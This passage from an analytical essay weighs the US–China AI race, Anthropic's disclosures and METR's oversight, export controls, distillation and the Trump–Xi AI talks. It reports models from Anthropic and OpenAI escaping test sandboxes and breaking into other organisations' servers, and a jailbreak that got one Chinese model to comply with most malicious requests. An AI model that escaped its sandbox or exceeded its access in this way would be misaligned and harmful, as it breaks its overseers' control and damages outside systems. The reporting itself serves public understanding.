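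Disclosure also makes it harder to compare companies, because one that never looks for incidents has none to report and may seem safer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four cases, which the company found later while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million more transcripts and found no other case as serious.

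METR has had much better access since then. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team on 15 October and cannot veto their analysis of the risks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

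The public and private versions of the August report differed on this point. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two. Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was probably true, but it left readers with less doubt than the company had.

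For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be right, and a company worried about a race should take that risk seriously. But the more a company fears its competitors, the less of its safety record it can show to the people it asks to trust it.

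Some critics doubt that METR can be a check at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that METR shares a building with some employees of AI companies, some of its staff have close social ties to them, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses these ties, and its unfavourable findings are some evidence of independence. In May 2026, for example, it concluded that Anthropic's previous report had not adequately supported the report's conclusion about automated research. But METR can't make Anthropic stop, and the company no longer promises to do so voluntarily.

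### Whether a safer entrant slows the race

None of these companies displaced the actor its founders feared. Google is still one of the leading developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with it. The case for founding them therefore depends on whether they made other developers more careful, and whether that outweighed any haste they added.

To compare the two effects, suppose two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and whichever does has a 20% chance of losing control of it. A third company then enters the race, with the same chance as the others of building it first but only a 10% chance of losing control if it does.

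| What the newcomer does | Overall chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 20% |
| Competes, with no effect on the others | 16.7% |
| Competes, and the hurry raises everyone's risk by a fifth | 20% |
| Competes, and its example cuts the others' risk to 15% | 13.3% |
| Stays out, but persuades the others to cut their risk to 15% | 15% |

In the fourth row, hurry would have to raise everyone's risk by half to cancel the gain. But if the newcomer could have been equally persuasive from outside, competing is better only if it raises everyone's risk by less than an eighth. Amodei argues that it could not have been, because companies and lawmakers listen much more to a developer at the frontier. The case for competing depends heavily on whether he is right.

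There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced its competitors. Four months after its pilot report, three of its largest competitors were taking part in METR's assessment. In July 2026, Axios described a letter that asked the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" AI, and took it as a sign that people across the competing laboratories increasingly shared Anthropic's main concern. Dubach warns that similar safety policies at several companies do not prove that one company led the others, because pressure from regulators could have produced them. Competitors also influenced Anthropic, since Kaplan gave their speed as the reason for weakening its pledge.

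Some evidence also suggests that these companies sped up AI development. OpenAI bid up researchers' pay from its first day and pressed for early results to prove itself, and its founders planned to spend billions on computing power. Anthropic and xAI then did similar things on a larger scale. But Google had the researchers, chips and money to move fast alone, and cheaper computing would have drawn other companies into the market anyway. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed if OpenAI or Anthropic had stayed out, so estimates of how much either of them sped it up are largely guesses.

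The emails do show how easily the reasoning spreads. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google. Brockman and Sutskever then used almost the same argument against Musk, and within eight years of OpenAI's founding, two of its former leaders had started their own companies. Each of these men could believe he was the more careful one. The founders also had ordinary motives, such as ambition and money, and might have started the companies without fearing a rival. For example, OpenAI says Musk told its founders in 2017 that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

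A company at the frontier could test its influence directly by publicly slowing down and seeing whether its competitors followed. In September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to pace itself, but he committed Anthropic to act alone only in letting in the evaluators.

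## The United States and China as evidence on the rival and the lead

Even if every American company agreed to slow down, advocates of a democratic lead would still cite China as a reason to continue. They assume that China would build decisive AI if the United States held back, that democracies can stay usefully ahead, and that democracies would be more careful. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on all three assumptions, though much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

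### Whether China is racing for AGI

In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS considers four interpretations of China's behaviour and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not "the North Star" for China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it might never be.

Specialists disagree even about the contents of a single official document, the "AI+" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says the plan makes no reference to AGI or superintelligence. Johnson (2025) argues in Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that the plan made "AGI-linked targets" part of China's goals for modernisation. Both could be right, because a reader could judge a target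 to be linked to AGI even if the plan never mentions AGI.

Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that matches human abilities. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. Transformer reads this as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any one approach.

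Johnson's case rests on government actions as well as wording. The Beijing city government and China's science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence when it opened in 2020, and several provinces have their own AGI initiatives. But the institute's director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that building ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He thinks a true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

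That view has official support. *China's Embodied AI* (Chang, Weber and Chou, 2025) documents state backing for AI in robots and drones, partly for commercial reasons and partly as a path to AGI. American Affairs describes another view, that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, as perhaps the most influential in Chinese policy. Even so, someone who judged China's ambitions only by its largest language models could miss a real attempt to build AGI. An attempt that depended on robots would probably move more slowly than the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner expects, which needs only software and computing power.

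China could hide its intentions behind official language more easily than it could hide large amounts of computing power. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which any serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion.

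This is better evidence than anything in a five-year plan, but China's restraint may partly reflect limited resources, and its aims might change if it had more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese companies because they have fewer advanced chips and less money.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government appears to be. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. This matters for premise 1 because the strongest claims about world domination concern superintelligence.

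China's behaviour so far also suggests that its leaders don't fully accept premise 1. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why the American lead had not done more damage to relations between the two countries. If Xi Jinping believed what American laboratories were predicting, Krejsa said, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". The panel largely left the question unanswered. Xi may not have believed the predictions, in which case he had less reason to race or to attack an American project.

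### A warning in the Communist Party's journal

That may be starting to change. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

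According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may still read it as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy. The essay does not propose slowing AI development. Its practical suggestions begin with climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because countries can cooperate on these without giving away much.

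The essay seems unlikely to be meant only to mislead Americans, because it appeared in a Party journal that publishes in Chinese. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter article for its website, repeated the warning eleven days later. An American sceptic could still read the essay as an attempt to get the United States to hold back, since it attacks "certain countries" for repeated export controls and blames them for the loss of trust that makes cooperation on military AI so difficult.

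The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects earlier official Chinese statements of concern, including one that compares uncontrolled AI to "a runaway wild horse" and calls for countries to ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur. The institute wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has reason to look for encouraging statements. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe.

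The essay weakens premise 6, that no agreement could stop both sides. A government that thinks AI could escape control has a selfish reason to want limits on it. But the same belief could frighten Beijing into trying to build such a system first, if it decided that Americans were about to build one carelessly. Tan's saviour premium would then apply to China as well.

### How far ahead the United States is

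Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on what they measure.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best U.S. and Chinese models at two or three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, relies mainly on a run of recent releases as evidence. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, ranked fourth overall among the 189 models compared by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

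The gap in chips is much wider. Anthropic's *2028* cites an analysis that projects the total computing power of the chips that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, and the American company Nvidia will produce. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also commented on Chinese chips after a presidential trip to China in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

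| What is compared | Estimate | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, May 2026 | United States at least several months ahead | Anthropic |
| Best models, after a narrowing | United States two or three months ahead | Asia Society |
| Overall ranking of Kimi K3, July 2026 | Fourth among 189 models | Zhou |
| Huawei's chip output, 2026 | 4% of Nvidia's computing power | Anthropic |
| Huawei's chip output, 2027 | 2% of Nvidia's computing power | Anthropic |
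| China's own chips, November 2026 | "Probably many years behind" | Bessent, in AsiaOne |

Everyone in the table is arguing for a position. Anthropic wants stricter chip controls, Bessent was defending the administration's policy, and Zhou wants to show the success of Chinese companies that let anyone download their models. Rankings go out of date quickly and cover only released models, so an American laboratory could be further ahead with a system it uses only internally.

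By these figures, Nvidia will produce 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 50 times as much in 2027, yet Chinese models are only months behind. Either China gets much of what it needs in other ways, or computing power matters less than the chip figures suggest. Anthropic's hope of a 12- to 24-month lead depends on the first explanation being correct.

### Whether export controls can widen the gap

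There is good evidence that China gets American computing power despite the controls. Anthropic cites a case in which US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites reports that DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, trained its latest model on banned chips. According to the *Financial Times*, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls did not forbid this, because they covered the sale of chips, not their remote use.

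AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict this remote access on 16 November 2026. The change is a fair test of Anthropic's argument. The loopholes were important if Chinese companies fall well behind over the next year or two, but advocates will need another explanation if those companies stay a few months behind.

Chinese companies have also learned to do more with fewer chips. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a US House committee that DeepSeek had developed a method called sparse attention, which reduces the computation and memory a model needs, and that other Chinese laboratories had adopted it. Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes many experiments, and therefore many chips. It expects the side with more computing power to find more improvements, especially once AI does much of the research.

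Controls may also push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* says the controls give Chinese policymakers an incentive to make the whole supply chain self-reliant. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy with a licence, while it tried to build its own. Anthropic doubts that the controls made much difference, since Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls began. China still cannot make the most advanced chips in quantity and has trouble making the high-speed memory they need.

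The controls have probably slowed China, as executives at several Chinese laboratories say, but whether they can produce a lead of a year or more is much less certain. Chips may also stop being the main constraint. Zhou reports a widespread view in the industry that electricity is becoming scarcer than chips, and Anthropic accepts that China has plenty of cheap energy.

### Distillation

On 8 September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation on an "industrial scale". Anthropic had already said that Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

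Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that during talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the American official is right, premise 2 becomes weaker. A company that trains its models on a competitor's outputs can catch up cheaply but will struggle to get far ahead that way. An American slowdown would then slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Amodei's claim that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" is most convincing if their progress is mainly their own.

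Distillation also makes racing less useful, because when an American company sells access to a stronger model, some of that model's capability soon reaches China. Better security could reduce this problem, as it could reduce the theft that worries Aschenbrenner. China could still be a threat even if it relies on copying, since its companies could combine distilled abilities with their own research, and a six-month-old model may still be dangerous.

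### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

In its paper *2028*, Anthropic cites figures on safety testing to argue that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. By 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic gives no matching count for American laboratories. The figures also cover only what laboratories disclosed, and a laboratory may run tests that it does not publish.

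Anthropic attributes the other figures to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This is stronger evidence because CAISI measured what the models did.

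The gap is too large to dismiss just because a US agency found it, and an independent assessment from April 2026 supports the same conclusion. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to weapons of mass destruction far less often than leading American models. Chinese developers seem to have had weaker protections against misuse in 2025 and early 2026.

This is only part of what "less careful" means in a preemption argument. A model that helps any criminal who asks is dangerous, but that does not show whether it would pursue aims of its own. Evidence of that would have to come from misalignment tests, and the four companies that took part in METR's first comparison were all American.

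Anthropic counts the release of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as a further danger because it lets anyone remove the model's safeguards. In May it said Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from releasing weights. That was premature, since Zhou lists three leading Chinese models, including Kimi K3, whose developers have since released the weights. According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers say open weights let security teams inspect and adapt the models for defence. Some American companies also support releasing weights, and Meta released those of one of its models in August 2026.

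Chinese commentators make the opposite accusation, that the United States pays too little attention to safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a restricted test of their hacking skills. The models reached the internet, worked out that the website Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got into its servers. Zhong (2026) cites the incident as proof of the accusation in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article on *Qiushi*'s website.

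One incident is weak evidence about a whole country, and outsiders know of this one largely because OpenAI disclosed it. But Zhong's article and Anthropic's paper show how each side can use real failures by the other to support its belief that it is safer. A neutral country would probably trust American companies more on misuse but have little basis for comparing how well the two sides could control a superintelligence.

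### Who controls American AI

Premise 3 also requires the democratic side to use its lead well, and that side includes companies and a government that want different things. In 2026 the Pentagon listed Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk", although the company had argued for American leadership in AI and held a Pentagon contract. Zhou mentions this alongside foreign reports that US forces used generative AI to select targets in Iran, and sees a deep conflict inside the US government over who controls the technology.

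Zhou has an interest in making the American system look disorderly, but the listing is a real problem for Anthropic's argument. *2028* says that responsibility for AI should rest with elected governments, and Amodei also wants firm limits on what those governments may do with it. A company can write such limits into its contracts, but a government that can label the company a security risk has a powerful way to punish it for insisting on them, so only a law could bind both the company and the government.

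A company may also know little about how the armed forces use its model. Claude reportedly ran in the targeting system that American forces used in the Iran war. Newsweek reports that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Palantir, which makes the targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

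The government may also want a share of the companies. Zhou writes that Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government.

An advocate could reply that a free society allows open conflict, and that few people would expect a Chinese company to dispute the army's use of its technology so openly. This openness is a real advantage over China, but it mostly helps to correct mistakes after they happen, whereas Amodei's proposed limits are meant to prevent them.

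### How the race became accepted in Washington

Transformer dates American officials' fear of an AI race with China to 2017, when the Chinese government announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. According to *The New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

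Other companies have used the argument too. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind China. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, funded a website claiming the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When OpenAI advised the Trump administration on its AI plan in 2025, it mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal.

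Alexandr Wang made the case most directly in a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*, in which he told Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". He took it out the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Later that year he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The Biden and Trump administrations agreed that there was an AI race with China but drew nearly opposite conclusions about chips. Some of President Biden's officials thought AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate, so they restricted China's access to chips from October 2022. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that winning meant getting the world to use American technology, and that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than China developing its own. Late in 2026 the government tightened the controls again.

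The story could still be true even though companies profited from it. Some of the people who designed Biden's controls were researchers who had long been sincerely concerned about catastrophic risk. Transformer criticises the influence of organisations that shaped those controls, and discloses that its own main funder also paid for work at some of them. Its better argument is that Washington came to treat a forecast about China as fact while China specialists still disagreed about it.

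The story has also affected people in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for those in China arguing for safety measures. That is one person's remark, but it describes how a race could become real, as Katzke and Futerman fear.

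Some Americans are planning for the possibility that China wins instead. CNAS found that AGI is not yet Beijing's main aim, but it still recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first. Jacob Stokes, a CNAS researcher, has urged American agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres.

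### What came of the talks between Trump and Xi

In an April 2025 report for CNAS, Bill Drexel argued that Beijing was too uncooperative for talks to achieve much, so the United States should extend its lead as far as possible. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a way to handle AI-related incidents and to speed up work towards military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House expected a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthrough, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026)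 notes that it left the dispute over technology unresolved.

On the day the governments announced these steps, Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" on AI, and he compared the fear that it could kill everyone to other "hoaxes", according to remarks reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also rejected working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

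Trump gave the American lead as his reason for refusing both to slow down and to cooperate, which counts against two claims that advocates make for a lead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect the leading country to use some of its advantage to be more cautious, and Anthropic thinks safety talks have the best chance when the United States is far ahead. A different president might reason differently, but the advocates' plan has to work with whoever is in office when the country has the lead.

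Trump became somewhat more open to limits. He met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they would "do some joint guardrails". Bessent said both leaders had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how far apart they remained on wider rules. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that they had not settled their differences over AI chips and export controls.

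The military agreement has a precedent. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recalls that Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima in late 2024 on the need for human control over nuclear weapons. Such promises are valuable if they make an accidental war less likely. They are also fairly easy to make, because neither government gives up any capability, and each would struggle to check from outside whether a person approved the other's attack. Nothing that Trump and Xi announced in 2026 limits how fast either country may develop AI.

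Chatham House, a think tank in London, judges that an enforceable limit is not politically feasible for now. The United States can regulate its own companies and sees no reason to accept international constraints, while China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. If so, premise 6 is true at present, but partly because the United States won't accept constraints. An American advocate who uses the premise to justify taking control would be relying on an obstacle that the United States helps to maintain.

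In September 2026 Amodei called for democracies to "coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible" (quoted in Ferguson 2026, *AIpocalypse Now*). Krasodomski (2026), in the Chatham House commentary *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but adds that nobody should use them as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

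The two governments could start with an agreement on AI and biological weapons. According to ChinaFile, there is a small but real chance of this, since neither country wants AI to help a terrorist group make such a weapon. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) likewise finds that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. An agreement could cover safeguards and model testing without requiring either side to reveal how close it was to AGI.
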